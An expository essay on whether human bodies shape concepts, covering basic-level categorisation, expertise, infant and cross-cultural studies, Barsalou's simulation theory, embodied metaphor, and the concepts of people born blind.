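Expertise can also be very narrow. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that someone who owns a collie may call it a collie and every other dog a dog, so one person could favour two levels within the same taxonomy.

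### Penguins, racing cars and faces

The favoured level can also change from one object to the next without any difference in knowledge. Jolicoeur, Gluck and Kosslyn argued in 1984 that each object has an *entry point*, now often called its *entry level*, at which a person first recognises it. For most objects this is the basic level, but penguins and racing cars are exceptions. People confirm that a penguin is a penguin faster than they confirm that it is a bird.

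In 1985, Murphy and Brownell explained these exceptions by informativeness and distinctiveness, the two qualities that Murphy thought made a level basic. *Robin* is informative but not distinctive, because robins look much like other small birds, while *penguin* is both. Penguins are also atypical birds, so people take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird. Tanaka and Taylor applied the same account to their experts, arguing that someone who knows what distinguishes a robin from other birds recognises it much as everyone recognises a penguin.

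The same person uses one level for a robin and another for a penguin, so the object changes while the body stays the same. The world-structure explanation easily accounts for this, because penguins have an unusual combination of features. The shared-body explanation gives no obvious reason to expect it, because most people do no more with penguins than with robins.

The level at which people recognise a face fastest depends on the other faces they are shown. It is usually the subordinate level, but D'Lauro et al. (2008) restored the basic-level advantage by making the faces in the experiment more alike.

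### Seeing an animal before seeing a bird

Rosch and colleagues proposed that people recognize an object as a *chair* before they recognize it as *furniture* or a *kitchen chair*. Jolicoeur, Gluck and Kosslyn found support for the basic level (*chair*) coming before the subordinate level (*kitchen chair*), since giving people less time to look at a picture harmed subordinate judgments more than basic ones. Later experiments with very brief pictures contradicted the claim that *chair* comes before *furniture*.

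Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009), in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, showed people photographs of natural scenes for 26 milliseconds each. Participants kept a finger on a button and lifted it if the photograph contained a target. The target was any animal in some blocks, and only a bird or only a dog in others. Eighteen people took part in the bird experiment and 18 in the dog experiment. Nobody saw the same photograph twice, but different people saw the same photographs with the broad and narrow targets, so the pictures could not explain a difference in results.

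In the first experiment, people took 394 milliseconds on average to respond to animals and 434 to respond to birds. In the second, they took 386 for animals and 452 for dogs. They also made more mistakes with the narrower targets, and at least 90% of the false alarms for those targets were to other animals. People looking for dogs wrongly responded to 38.5% of the bears. People looking for birds did so for only 6% of the bears, and tended to respond wrongly to insects and sea animals instead.

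People took longer to find a dog than an animal only when they had to tell dogs from other animals. In a follow-up with 14 people, finding an animal took 395 milliseconds. Finding a dog took 391 milliseconds when none of the other photographs contained animals, 459 when half of them did and 478 when all of them did. When there were no other animals, people could find the dogs by looking for any animal.

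Macé and colleagues inferred that vision first produces a coarse representation, which is enough to detect an animal, and takes longer to produce one detailed enough to identify a bird. They could not say what the coarse representation contains, and allowed that it may be only a set of typical animal features, such as eyes or legs. If so, what people do at 390 milliseconds is closer to noticing signs of an animal than to applying the concept *animal*. The study tested only animals, so it does not show that people see furniture before they see a chair.

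They suspected that earlier experiments had favoured the basic level because those experiments involved names. Responses usually took more than 600 milliseconds, by which time vision has produced enough detail to tell a dog from a bear, and "dog" is the word people are used to applying. *Object Categorization Processing Differs According to Category Level* (Taniguchi, Kuraguchi and colleagues, 2020) reports the usual basic-level advantage in a task with names. Students saw a line drawing for 150 milliseconds, with a name before or after it, and judged whether the two matched. They averaged 625 milliseconds for basic-level names and 705 for superordinate ones, and were faster at the basic level whether the name came first or second. A different group did each level, so part of the gap could be a difference between the groups.

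The basic level therefore doesn't come first when people detect animals, though it still does when they match common names to pictures. This barely weakens Lakoff and Johnson's version of the shared-body explanation, because its four conditions concern images, shapes, movements and knowledge, not speed. But anyone who claims that human bodies and brains make people recognize things at the basic level first would have to explain why people can spot an animal before they can tell that it is a bird.

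### Sinks and bathtubs

Infants also seem to understand some broad categories before narrower ones. Mandler and McDonough (2000), in *Advancing Downward to the Basic Level*, had an experimenter act out an event with small replicas, such as washing a plate in a toy sink. The child then received the plate, a different sink and a bathtub, and the researchers recorded whether the child first used the sink or the bathtub to imitate the event. The other events were hammering, brushing a puppet's hair, and sitting on a chair at a table, where the wrong choice was a toilet.

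Each age group had eight children. Out of four events, 14-month-olds used the right object first in 1.25 on average and the wrong one first in 1.63. The 19-month-olds averaged 2.75 right and 1.00 wrong, and the 24-month-olds 3.00 and 1.00. The youngest children seemed to treat bathtubs and sinks alike as places for washing.

Gibson's idea of an affordance suggests that the infants may instead have been choosing any object that physically allowed the action, since a toilet does offer a seat and a toothbrush can go through hair. Mandler and McDonough tested this by giving eight other 14-month-olds objects that would work equally well but came from unrelated categories, such as a bed for washing the plate, a spoon for brushing hair, and a toy car with a flat roof about as high as the chair's seat. On average, these children chose the right object in 2.63 cases and the wrong one in 0.50. They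 knew more about washing and sitting than which shapes make them possible, but had not yet learned the finer distinctions that adults make.

Results for animals were less regular. In two events, such as putting a bird in a nest when a rabbit was also available, 14-month-olds chose the right animal 1.00 times on average and the wrong one 0.25 times. The 19-month-olds chose the right and wrong animals equally often, and the 24-month-olds were nearly always right. With eight children per group, this irregularity is not surprising.

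Mandler concludes that infants' first concepts are "abstract and global in nature" rather than basic-level. Similarly, in *The Development of Object Categorization in Young Children*, Bornstein and Arterberry (2010) recorded the order in which 80 children aged 12 to 30 months touched animals, vehicles, fruit and furniture, and found that more inclusive categories emerged before less inclusive ones.

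The main evidence against this comes from much younger infants. By three to four months they can distinguish cats from dogs in photographs, according to *Infants rapid learning about self propelled objects* (2017), and they can also form broader groups such as animals and furniture. Mandler and McDonough accept that infants see these differences but argue that an infant can see that tables differ from chairs without knowing what each is for. The 1976 experiments are harder to reconcile with Mandler's view. Three-year-olds often failed to match two things that shared only a superordinate category, which suggests that broad categories were still difficult for them when members looked different.

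Age is also a less clean test than expertise, because infants differ from adults in body as well as knowledge. A 14-month-old is much smaller than an adult and cannot wash dishes or use a hammer properly. Infants could therefore favour different categories from adults even if the shared-body explanation is correct.

### Maya elders and Michigan students

Knowledge of plants and animals differs between whole societies as well as between individuals. The students in the 1976 study treated *tree*, *fish* and *bird* as basic. Tanaka and Taylor cite Dougherty's finding that the Tzeltal Maya of southern Mexico identify common plants and animals one level lower, at the level of *oak*. Stross found that Tzeltal children learn these narrower names before the broader ones. Dougherty attributed the difference to people losing their knowledge of narrower kinds when they lose contact with the natural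 world.

In *Generic Species and Basic Levels*, Atran, Estin and colleagues (1997) asked whether such differences extend to reasoning. They compared 21 students who had grown up in Michigan with 12 Itzaj Maya from a village in the Guatemalan rainforest. Most of the Itzaj were between 50 and 80 years old, and their community had lived by farming, hunting and tending the forest. Each person answered more than 50 questions about whether a property of one category also applies to a broader one. For example, if all black vultures can catch a certain blood disease, can all other birds catch it? The questions for the students also covered proteins and enzymes.

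Both groups were fairly willing to extend a property from a narrow kind up to the level of *oak* or *vulture*, and much less willing to extend it from there to all trees or all birds. So the students reasoned best at the same level as the Itzaj, although the 1976 students had named things one level higher. The two groups differed only in a smaller effect. The students were more willing to extend a property to all trees than to all plants, while the Itzaj were not, which suggests that *tree* still had some special status for the students.

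Atran and colleagues attribute the agreement to a human tendency to assume that each kind of living thing has a hidden nature that causes its typical appearance and behaviour. On this view, a student who could not tell an oak from a maple would still expect all oaks to be alike inside. The agreement would then come from a shared feature of human minds, rather than from a shared way of moving or a cluster of visible features.

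The wording of the questions offers a simpler explanation. "Red oak" contains the word "oak", and the Itzaj name for a black vulture contains the name for a vulture, but neither contains the word for a tree or a bird. Anyone who relies on the names will be more confident up to the level of *oak* than above it. Students who know little about trees may have had little information besides the names.

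### How far the favoured level moves

These shifts rule out the simplest shared-body explanation, in which a human body alone fixes the preferred level, but the shifts are small. None of the 24 experts in the naming experiment called a dog or bird an "animal". The birdwatchers moved only one level down, to *robin*, and still confirmed "bird" as quickly as "robin". Category utility can similarly favour a narrower level once an observer knows enough extra features at that level.

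Knowledge changes which level people use only within a narrow range, but this does not show that human eyes and hands set the limits, because the structure of the world would produce a narrow range as well. Dogs share a shape that birds lack whether or not someone can tell a collie from a beagle, and an expert who learns new features of collies still knows the features that dogs share.

Comparisons between people with similar bodies cannot show which of the two sets the limits.

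## Are concepts, including abstract ones, built from bodily experience?

The body could also matter in a way that tests of naming and speed do not reveal. Thinking about a chair might partly re-use the brain states that occur when a person sees chairs and sits on them. Bodily experience would then be part of the concept itself, and a mind with a different body would have a different concept even if it used the same word. Psychologists call this re-use *simulation*, and *Perceptual symbol systems* (Barsalou, 1999) presents the best-known theory of it.

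### From seeing a car to thinking of one

The process starts when a person looks at, say, a car, and neurons in the sensory and motor areas of the brain respond to its edges, colours and movements. The person attends to one aspect, such as the shape of a door, and the brain stores a record of the neurons that represent it. Barsalou calls this record a *perceptual symbol*. He uses "perceptual" broadly, to include hearing, touch, taste, smell, the sense of one's own posture and movement, and introspection. Because perceptual symbols are records of neural activity and not conscious pictures, people who experience little or no mental imagery can have them too.

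The brain then organises these records into a *frame*. As the person walks round the car and looks into the trunk, the brain adds the new records to a spatial layout of the whole car, with regions for the doors, wheels and windows. A second car reminds the person of the first. The old layout guides their attention to the same regions, and the brain stores its records of the second car's doors alongside those of the first. Frequently used links grow stronger, while rival contents of the same region inhibit each other.

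Later the person can think of a car when none is present, by partly reactivating the sensory and motor areas. Some regions of the frame become active, and the stored contents compete to fill them. The strongest combination fills them unless the context favours another. The resulting simulation is always sketchy and sometimes wrong. Barsalou uses the term *simulator* for the frame together with the simulations it can produce, and he equates a concept with a simulator.

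People also use simulators to sort objects. Something is a car if the simulator for cars can produce a satisfactory simulation of it. Once a person has recognised a thing, they can simulate what they do not perceive, such as the back of a computer or the feel of its keys. In Barsalou's example, a diner who wants to hide from someone entering a restaurant picks a newspaper over a matchbook by simulating whether each would cover their face. People can also combine simulators. It is easy to imagine a running chair, because a chair has legs, but hard to imagine a running watermelon.

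Barsalou's opponents hold that concepts consist of *amodal* symbols, which belong to no particular sense. Like the word "chair", an amodal symbol for a chair does not resemble a chair. Barsalou objects that nobody has explained how the brain translates perception into such symbols or how the symbols are connected back to things in the world. He also objects that amodal theories can accommodate any experimental result after the fact. This criticism applies, less strongly, to his own theory, because he presents it as a high-level account and leaves many of its mechanisms unspecified.

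### What simulation adds to the basic level

Lakoff and Johnson characterised the basic level partly as the highest level at which one mental image can stand for a whole category and people use similar movements for its members. Frames may explain why this level would be useful. The back of a second chair fits the region of the frame that the first chair's back occupied, and people repeat the movements of sitting down from chair to chair. A lamp and a bed share no such layout, so experiences of them could not easily build up in one spatial frame. To think of furniture, a person would probably have to simulate particular pieces.

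This extends Barsalou's theory, because he explicitly leaves open how people divide the world into categories and why they attend to some features and not others. It has two gaps. First, a second chair can bring the first to mind only if it already resembles it, so frames depend on similarities that are part of the world-structure explanation. Second, kitchen chairs resemble each other in layout at least as closely as chairs in general do, so frames, like motor programmes, don't explain why people prefer "chair" to "kitchen chair".

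The theory even weakens one argument for the body's role. Nobody can picture furniture in general, but a perceptual symbol need not be a picture. Barsalou imagines some neurons that respond to a line of any length and others that respond to a corner of any angle. Three of each, suitably connected, could represent triangles in general, even though people may only be able to consciously picture triangles of a particular shape. In the same way, people could still have a general representation of furniture that they cannot picture.

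Barsalou argues that different people should develop similar simulators because they share a cognitive system, experience of the physical world, and social institutions that create conventions. These correspond roughly to shared bodies, the structure of the world and shared language, but he does not estimate how much each contributes. He also reports an unpublished study in which people conceptualised the same category in widely varying ways but almost always accepted each other's versions as correct. On his account, people have an adequate concept of a chair if they can simulate the chairs typical of their culture and the activities that go with them. A creature that had never sat down would not meet this standard, though it might be able to simulate how chairs look.

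### The cost of changing senses

One way to test for simulation is to look for the side effects of perception in tasks that involve only words. In tasks that mix lights, tones and touches, people detect a tone more slowly after a light than after another tone. If people partly re-use their hearing to verify that a blender can be loud, they should also respond more slowly after a question about taste than after one about sound.

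Pecher, Zeelenberg and Barsalou (2003), in *Verifying Different Modality Properties for Concepts Produces Switching Costs*, tested this on 64 volunteers at Emory University. The volunteers read a concept and a property, such as "BLENDER can be LOUD", and pressed a key to say whether the property was usually true. Each property belonged mainly to sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or action. Half the volunteers read "LOUD" after another sound property, as in rustling leaves, and the other half read it after a property from a different sense, as in tart cranberries. Only 50 of the 150 question pairs were used for the comparison, and the rest hid the purpose of the experiment. Nobody was told to imagine anything.

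People were slower after a change of sense, by 29 milliseconds when the concept and property appeared together and by 20 milliseconds when the concept appeared first. This slowdown was statistically significant overall and did not differ reliably between the two conditions.

Pecher and colleagues also tested whether word associations could explain the result, for example if "rustling" makes people think of "loud". They gave 88 other volunteers pairs of strongly associated properties, such as "spotless" and "clean". On average, 23% of people in an earlier study had produced the second word when given the first. These associations sped up responses by only 1 millisecond, while a change of sense slowed them by 41 milliseconds. However, the direct comparison between the two effects just missed significance (p = 0.056), so the evidence against the association explanation is weaker than these figures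 suggest.

The effect also varied across the senses. Pecher and colleagues list the slowdown after a change for each sense in four sets of results, one of them unpublished. The slowdown averages about 39 milliseconds for action and 31 for sight, but only 11 for hearing, where people responded slightly faster after a change in two of the four sets. This variation is unsurprising with so few properties for each sense.

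In a later study, *Perceptual processing affects conceptual processing*, van Dantzig, Pecher and colleagues (2008) mixed questions about properties with trials in which people perceived something. People verified a property more slowly when the perceptual trial before it involved a different sense from the property. This strengthens the case that perception and concepts share some resources, because the delay occurred even when the preceding trial was perceptual rather than another sentence.

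### Words that carry traces of the senses

Even without associations between particular pairs of words, language might group words by the bodily sense they relate to. In *A Taste of Words*, Louwerse and Connell (2011) used 423 adjectives that people had rated for how strongly they experience the property each one names through sight, touch, hearing, smell and taste. They counted how often these adjectives occurred within a few words of each other in a collection of a trillion words, then used a statistical method to reduce the counts to three patterns.

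One pattern matched the words for sight and touch, another those for smell and taste, and the third those for hearing. Using these patterns alone, Louwerse and Connell identified 84% of the hearing words, 74% of the smell and taste words and 67% of the sight and touch words. Depending on the group, they also wrongly included 10% to 17% of the other words. The method could not separate sight from touch or smell from taste, but these pairs also go together in people's ratings, and people can usually see what they can touch.

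The two accounts therefore make different predictions about switching from sight to touch. Both senses fall within the same one of the three word groups, so the switch should not slow people down if they rely on language. Louwerse and Connell reanalysed an experiment with usable data from 24 participants and found that the three word groups best explained fast responses, while the separate senses best explained slow ones. They concluded that people first make a rough judgement from patterns of words and then run a more precise simulation.

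*Modality switch effects emerge early and increase throughout conceptual processing*, a study of electrical brain responses, offers similar evidence. In it, faster participants registered a change from hearing to sight more clearly than one from touch to sight, while slower participants registered all the changes about equally.

An explanation based on word patterns still depends partly on the body. "Sour" and "bitter" occur together in text because people wrote about what they tasted. An observer without a sense of taste could recover the grouping from the text, much as an observer without legs could recognise stairs from the regular height of their steps. Language models, which learn from far more of this text, may do the same. If word patterns are enough for people's quick judgements, people also need simulation less than Barsalou's theory suggests.

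### Part of understanding, or an accompaniment?

Mahon and Caramazza argued in 2008 that even if sensory and motor areas become active whenever people think about things, this activity may only accompany understanding. A person might first grasp what "hammer" means through an amodal concept, and activity might then spread to the areas that control the hand, just as a familiar song can make a listener tap a foot, though the tapping plays no part in recognising the song.

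The delay when people switch between senses cannot settle this question. It would occur if people used their hearing to decide that blenders are loud, but also if they decided by other means and their attention then drifted to hearing, because attention would still have to shift away from hearing for the next question. The theories differ in what they predict if the sensory or motor activity is missing, which should impair understanding if the activity is part of the concept but not if it only accompanies the concept.

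Barsalou's best evidence comes from brain damage. According to the studies he reviews, damage to visual areas impairs thinking about categories that people know mainly by sight, such as birds, while damage to motor and touch areas impairs thinking about tools. We would not expect this if activity in these areas were only a side effect of thinking. But brain injuries rarely stay within one area, so a patient who struggles with questions about tools may have lost nearby tissue that does something else. People who never had sight or hands are a cleaner test because we know which experiences they lack.

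Barsalou also has a theoretical reply. If perceptual memories of dogs are what connect an amodal symbol for a dog to actual dogs, he argues, then the memories are enough on their own and the symbol is redundant. This would be convincing if the memories were always necessary. But if someone can reason about dogs normally after losing the memories, the symbol was not redundant. The dispute therefore depends on evidence about which part a person can do without, and further findings of activity in sensory and motor areas will not resolve it.

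### Bodily experience and the basic-level advantage

Most studies of simulation use ordinary words without asking which level of a taxonomy they belong to. An exception is *The effects of sensorimotor and linguistic information on the basic-level advantage*, in which van Hoef, Connell and Lynott (2023) asked whether people are fastest at the basic level because the concepts that a word and a picture bring to mind overlap most there, in bodily experience, in language or in both.

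To measure bodily experience, they used existing ratings of words on 11 scales from 0 to 5. Six scales concern the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concern actions with the foot, hand, head, mouth and torso. Each concept is therefore a list of 11 numbers. The *sensorimotor distance* between two concepts u and v is

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching ratings, and |u| is the square root of the sum of u's squared ratings. Suppose there are only two scales, and people rate an apple 4 for sight and 3 for the hand, and a star 5 for sight and 0 for the hand. The distance is 1 − 20/(5 × 5) = 0.2. Removing the hand ratings, as for an observer without hands, reduces the distance to zero, so the measure depends on the body of whoever gives the ratings.

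With the real ratings, *dog* is 0.01 from *animal* and 0.24 from *spaghetti*. Van Hoef and colleagues calculated *linguistic distance* with the same formula, using counts of the words that occur near each name in 200 million words of British subtitles. On this measure, *dog* is 0.23 from *animal* and 0.46 from *spaghetti*.

In the first experiment, 30 people at Lancaster University read a name and then judged whether a picture matched it. Each of the 72 pictures had a superordinate, a basic and a subordinate name, such as "animal", "dog" and "Labrador". People were 37 milliseconds slower with subordinate names than with basic ones, and 84 milliseconds slower with superordinate names than with basic ones. Superordinate and basic names were about equally common in subtitles, so word frequency cannot explain why "animal" was slower than "dog". It might explain part of the delay for "Labrador",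 since subordinate names were roughly 30 times rarer.

Van Hoef and colleagues then compared two kinds of statistical model. One used only whether a name was subordinate, basic or superordinate. The other used the distances between that name and the name they assumed people would give the picture. The table shows which kind fitted better in three experiments and gives the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the data were under the better model than under the other.

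| Experiment | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 30 people | Distance, by 4.7 | Levels, by 165 |
| Online repeat, 25 people | Distance, by 6.2 | Levels, by 7.9 million |
| New pictures, 43 people | Distance, by 832 | Distance, by 3.2 × 10¹¹ |

Sensorimotor distance predicted speed at least as well as the three levels did in every experiment, though the online result fell short of the factor of 10 that the researchers had required in advance. Distance predicted accuracy much worse than the levels did in the first two experiments, but better in the third.

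The third experiment differed in how the researchers decided what people would call each picture. In the first two they had assumed that everyone silently calls a picture of a Labrador "dog". For the third they used records of what people had actually called each picture, and weighted the distances accordingly. For example, 81% had called one picture "dog" and 19% had called it "Labrador". The linguistic distance between "dog" and "Labrador" is 0.519, so the distance between the name "dog" and this picture was

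0.81 × 0 + 0.19 × 0.519 ≈ 0.099

With these weights, language also helped to predict speed, which it had not reliably done before. People were up to 133 milliseconds slower at the greatest sensorimotor distance and up to 96 milliseconds slower at the greatest linguistic distance.

The third experiment is good evidence that overlap in experience and language affects how quickly people match names to pictures, but not that either one creates the basic level. In the first two experiments, the distance for a basic-level name was zero by definition, because the researchers had assumed that people name pictures at that level. In the third, the preference came from the naming records. In all three, the model took people's preference for "dog" as an input and predicted its consequences. It doesn't explain why people prefer "dog" in the first place, whether because of the structure of the world, their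 bodies or what they heard as children.

The results depend heavily on these assumptions. In a further analysis, Van Hoef and colleagues tested the assumption that people silently gave untypical examples subordinate names, and chose the cut-off for "untypical" that best fitted the response times. This greatly improved their predictions of response times. But the best cut-off implied that people silently gave subordinate names to 49 of the 72 pictures, whereas students in the 1976 naming experiment almost always wrote basic-level names. The two studies used different pictures, and silent names may differ from written ones, but the cut-off probably fitted the data for some other reason.

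The 11 ratings are also crude. They record that people experience a dog mainly by sight, hearing and touch, but not its shape or how a hand moves when stroking it. Two things that people grasp in different ways could get the same rating for the hand, so the measure captures little about the motor programmes that the shared-body explanation relies on. Van Hoef and colleagues also did not compare their distances with a feature-based measure such as category utility, so their results do not show that simulation predicts the basic level better than feature clusters do.

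### Containers, paths, and up and down

People can see and touch chairs and dogs, but nobody can touch a theory, a debt or a category. In *On the Bodily Basis of Human Cognition*, Das Gupta (2021) claims that people's understanding of abstract concepts is still rooted in bodily experience. He contrasts this with the logician Gottlob Frege's view that concepts are objective and don't belong to anyone's mind. On Frege's view, a human and a creature with an entirely different body could grasp the same concept.

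Lakoff and Johnson link abstract concepts to the body through *image schemas*, which are simple patterns that recur in bodily experience. The *container* schema has an inside, a boundary and an outside, and people find it in cups, rooms and their own bodies. The *path* schema has a starting point, a route and an end, like a walk across a room. The *up–down* schema comes from standing upright in a world with gravity. People understand an abstract subject by mapping one of these patterns onto it. For example, people describe prices as rising because adding things to a pile makes it higher, and they say a project with no result is "getting nowhere".

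Categories are themselves a good example. People say that a penguin falls *into* the category *bird* and a bat falls *outside* it. On Lakoff and Johnson's account, such phrases reflect a systematic mapping from containers:

| Container | Category |
|---|---|
| A thing inside | A member |
| The boundary | What separates members from non-members |
| A small container inside a larger one | A subordinate category within a broader one |
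| Taking a thing out | Deciding that it is not a member after all |

The mapping carries over inferences as well as words. If a coin is in a purse and the purse is in a bag, the coin is in the bag. Anyone who has handled purses and bags knows this without studying logic. The same inference, applied to categories, gives the rule on which taxonomies depend: if every kitchen chair is a chair and every chair is furniture, every kitchen chair is furniture. This is the proposal's most impressive feature, because it offers a bodily origin for a piece of reasoning as well as for a figure of speech.

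But the mapping also leads to conclusions that people do not draw. The category *coin* never runs out of room the way a purse can. A coin cannot be in two separate purses at once, but an animal can be both a dog and a pet, even though neither category contains the other. A coin is either in the purse or not, whereas people find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. And if everything in a bag is wet, everything in a purse inside it is wet too. Morris and Murphy found that people do not always extend what is true of a category to its subordinates in this way.

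To know which conclusions about containers also hold for categories, a person must already know something about categories that does not come from containers. This is a serious problem for the claim that people understand categories *through* containers, but not for the weaker claim that containers help people learn or talk about categories.

Murphy objected in 1996 that people who speak in metaphors need not think in them. "Falls into" may have a second meaning that English speakers learn, just as they learn that a table has legs without thinking of it as an animal. Or containment and class inclusion may have a similar structure, so that the same words suit both. The body would then explain where the phrase came from but not what the concept consists of. More examples of the phrase cannot answer this objection, since both sides expect people to talk this way. The evidence has to come from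 something other than speech, such as differences in how people with different bodies reason.

Everyday talk about time shows that the same bodily experience can support conflicting metaphors. English speakers say both that they are approaching the holidays and that the holidays are approaching. In the first phrase the speaker moves through time, and in the second time moves towards a stationary speaker. "The years before us" are in the future, but "the years before the war" came earlier than the war. People walk forwards whichever metaphor they use, so the body limits which metaphors are available, but convention must determine which one a phrase uses.

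Barsalou proposes a different bodily source for abstract concepts, one that does not need metaphor. People can attend to events in their own minds, such as comparing, remembering or feeling angry, as well as to things outside. To form the concept *compare*, a person attends to the act of comparing and ignores the particular things compared. Abstract concepts would then be simulations of physical events combined with such inner states. He cites, as evidence that people introspect in similar ways, a finding that speakers in different cultures organise verbs like "know" and "guess" along the same dimensions, such as certainty.

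This makes abstract concepts depend less on arms and legs than Lakoff and Johnson's account does. A creature with wheels might never learn what it is like to stand upright, but it could still have the concept *compare* if it compared things and could attend to its own comparing. Concepts such as *compare* could be more widely shared by creatures with different bodies than *chair* is, even though they seem harder to point at.

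Studies of abstract categories suggest that people use both experience and language. Van Hoef and colleagues describe a study in which people had a minute to name as many members as they could of concrete categories, such as fruit, and abstract ones, such as science. Sensorimotor and linguistic distance both helped predict which members people named and in what order, and the pattern was the same for both kinds of category. But sensorimotor experience alone was not enough for categories such as *art form*. Painting and dance share few movements or sensations, so a child probably learns that they belong together from other people rather than from doing both.

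## What do people born without sight or without hands show?

If people think about a thing using the senses and limbs through which they know it, someone born without one of those senses or limbs should have a different concept of it. Researchers can test this by studying people born blind or without hands, who have lacked one known kind of experience from birth but live among the same objects as everyone else.

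According to Barsalou's theory, a person blind from birth can simulate how a cup feels but not how a zebra looks, so their concepts should differ most from other people's for things known mainly by sight and least for things people handle. Someone born without hands should have an ordinary concept of a zebra but an unusual one of a hammer. Mahon and Caramazza argued that sensory and motor activity only accompanies understanding. If so, neither person's concepts should differ much, provided they can learn the same facts another way.

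If shared bodies explain the basic level, people born without sight or without hands might prefer a different level for some things. If the structure of the world explains it, they should prefer the usual level as long as their other senses detect enough of the features that cluster. If people learn the level from their language, they should prefer the usual level whatever they can detect. A preference for the usual level would fit more than one explanation, but a different preference would be hard to explain by language alone.

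### Looking with the hands

Landau and Gleitman (1984), in *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child*, followed three blind children from about 18 months to five years. The children's speech developed normally after a mild delay, and they said "look" and "see" at about 30 months, often as early as sighted children do. To find out what they meant by these words, the researchers tested one blind three-year-old and four blindfolded sighted children of the same age.

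When asked to touch a table, all the children tapped or banged it. When asked to look at it, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it, while the blind child kept her head still and moved her hands all over its surfaces. When told to touch the table but not look at it, she banged it, and when told she could now look, she explored it. Landau and Gleitman concluded that all the children understood "look" to mean exploring something with the main sense they used to learn about objects.

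The blind child also knew how looking works for sighted people. When asked to let her mother touch an object, she put it in her mother's hand, but when asked to let her mother see it, she usually held it up at a distance. When asked to let her mother see the back of her trousers, she turned round as needed. To stop her mother from seeing something, she put her own body in the way.

Simulation can explain the first meaning, since the child could re-use her experience of exploring with her hands. The second is harder to explain because she had never seen anything. She could have learned the rules of sight from how people reacted to her, and language probably helped. Landau and Gleitman studied 15 hours of video of the mother talking to her. The mother tended to say "look" when an object was within the child's reach, but she used most of her common verbs that way too. Only "look" and "see" also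 occurred in sentences such as "Let's see if Granny's home", while "give" and "put" occurred with an object and a recipient or place. Whether an object was within reach and the kinds of sentence a verb occurred in were together enough to distinguish every common verb from the others.

This evidence about the meaning of "look" comes from one child, and verbs of perception are a special case. Most basic-level categories are of objects, which a blind person may know through touch and hearing as well as from what people say.

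### What blind adults know about animals

Large wild animals are a harder case, because few blind people have touched one. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults who were blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Another 35 sighted people did some of the tasks online for comparison. Participants read animals' names on cards, in Braille or print, and sorted 30 of them into as many groups as they liked, first by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour.

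For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the proportion of people who put both in the same pile, then how strongly these proportions correlated between the blind and sighted groups. The table also shows how well an individual's sorting matched the sighted group's on average, after a standard transformation of the correlations. The last column shows how easily sighted people could put each quality into words.

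| Sorted by | Correlation between groups | Match with sighted group: sighted person | Match with sighted group: blind person | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Ease of description is the chance that two words picked at random from those people used for an animal's pile are the same. If N is the number of words and n the number of times people used a particular one, it is

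D = Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

For example, if eight people say "white" and two say "pale", D is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1)/(10 × 9), or about 0.64.

Of the qualities tested, blind people knew least about animals' colour. If they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known most about colour, because it is the easiest quality to describe. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people instead infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. For example, someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that its breast is red.

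The blind participants' answers support this. Half wrongly said that a hippo has fur, as most land mammals do, while nearly all the sighted participants said it has skin. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, but 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Most blind people also said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so most sighted people said skin.

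The evidence from colour is weaker than it first appears, because people may seldom mention things that are easy to describe. Sighted speakers have little reason to say that a polar bear is white. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, argued that the language blind people hear does not help them learn these colours. If so, blind people might learn well from descriptions but not hear enough of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that people talk less about animals' colours than about their shapes. They also could not rule out the philosopher John Locke's older explanation that a blind person knows from touch what "round" means but can connect "white" only with other words.

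Blind people do understand a good deal about colour in general, such as that orange is more like red than like blue. Kim and colleagues also recount, from Landau and Gleitman's 1985 book *Language and Experience*, that a blind four-year-old named Kelli knew that people can perceive colours only with their eyes and that ideas have no colour. So the gap in blind adults' knowledge was mostly about which animal has which colour.

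### Agreement about birds, disagreement about bears

Blind and sighted people agreed more about broad groups of animals than about the animals within them. Both separated birds from sea animals and from four-legged land mammals. When sorting by shape, only sighted people distinguished gorillas, bears, pandas and sloths from the other land mammals. Both ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people consistently ranked bears as larger than cows.

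This matters for the basic level because *bear* and *cow* are more useful categories than *land mammal* when people know how bears and cows differ. According to category utility, someone who detects fewer of these differences has more reason to use the broader category. Blindness seems to remove fewer of the important differences for *bird*, the level that city-dwelling Americans already prefer.

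But appearance is only part of what people know about animals. When participants sorted the same animals by where they live, blind people agreed with the sighted group about as much as sighted people agreed with each other, though they agreed less when sorting by what the animals eat. A blind person may therefore know enough about bears for *bear* to remain a useful category. Kim and colleagues also gave participants the names of all the animals, so they never had to choose between "bear" and "animal".

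*Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports a similar pattern for birds. Blind and sighted people differed more in judging how alike two birds, such as a crow and a dove, or two mammals were than in comparing places, such as a swamp and a bay. They agreed least about birds, which blind people tended to rate as more alike than sighted people did. The blind participants' brains still showed a robust specialisation for living things.

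Differences like these need not come from blindness alone. Sighted city-dwellers rely heavily on appearance when they compare animals, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and habitat, so sighted birdwatchers would also disagree with other sighted people.

### Objects that people can touch

Blind people's concepts differ less from sighted people's for things they can handle. In a 2025 study, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals*, participants used silent gestures to represent words and also listed features for them. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large to handle, but just as often for objects they could handle. For *banana*, people in both groups might mime peeling one, but sighted people were more likely to go on to mime eating it or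 trace its outline. Blind people also listed fewer perceptual features for animals than sighted people did.

Simulation theory predicts this order, with the largest differences for things people know mainly by sight. But anyone who learns facts by touching things would also know less about elephants than about bananas, whatever form their concepts take.

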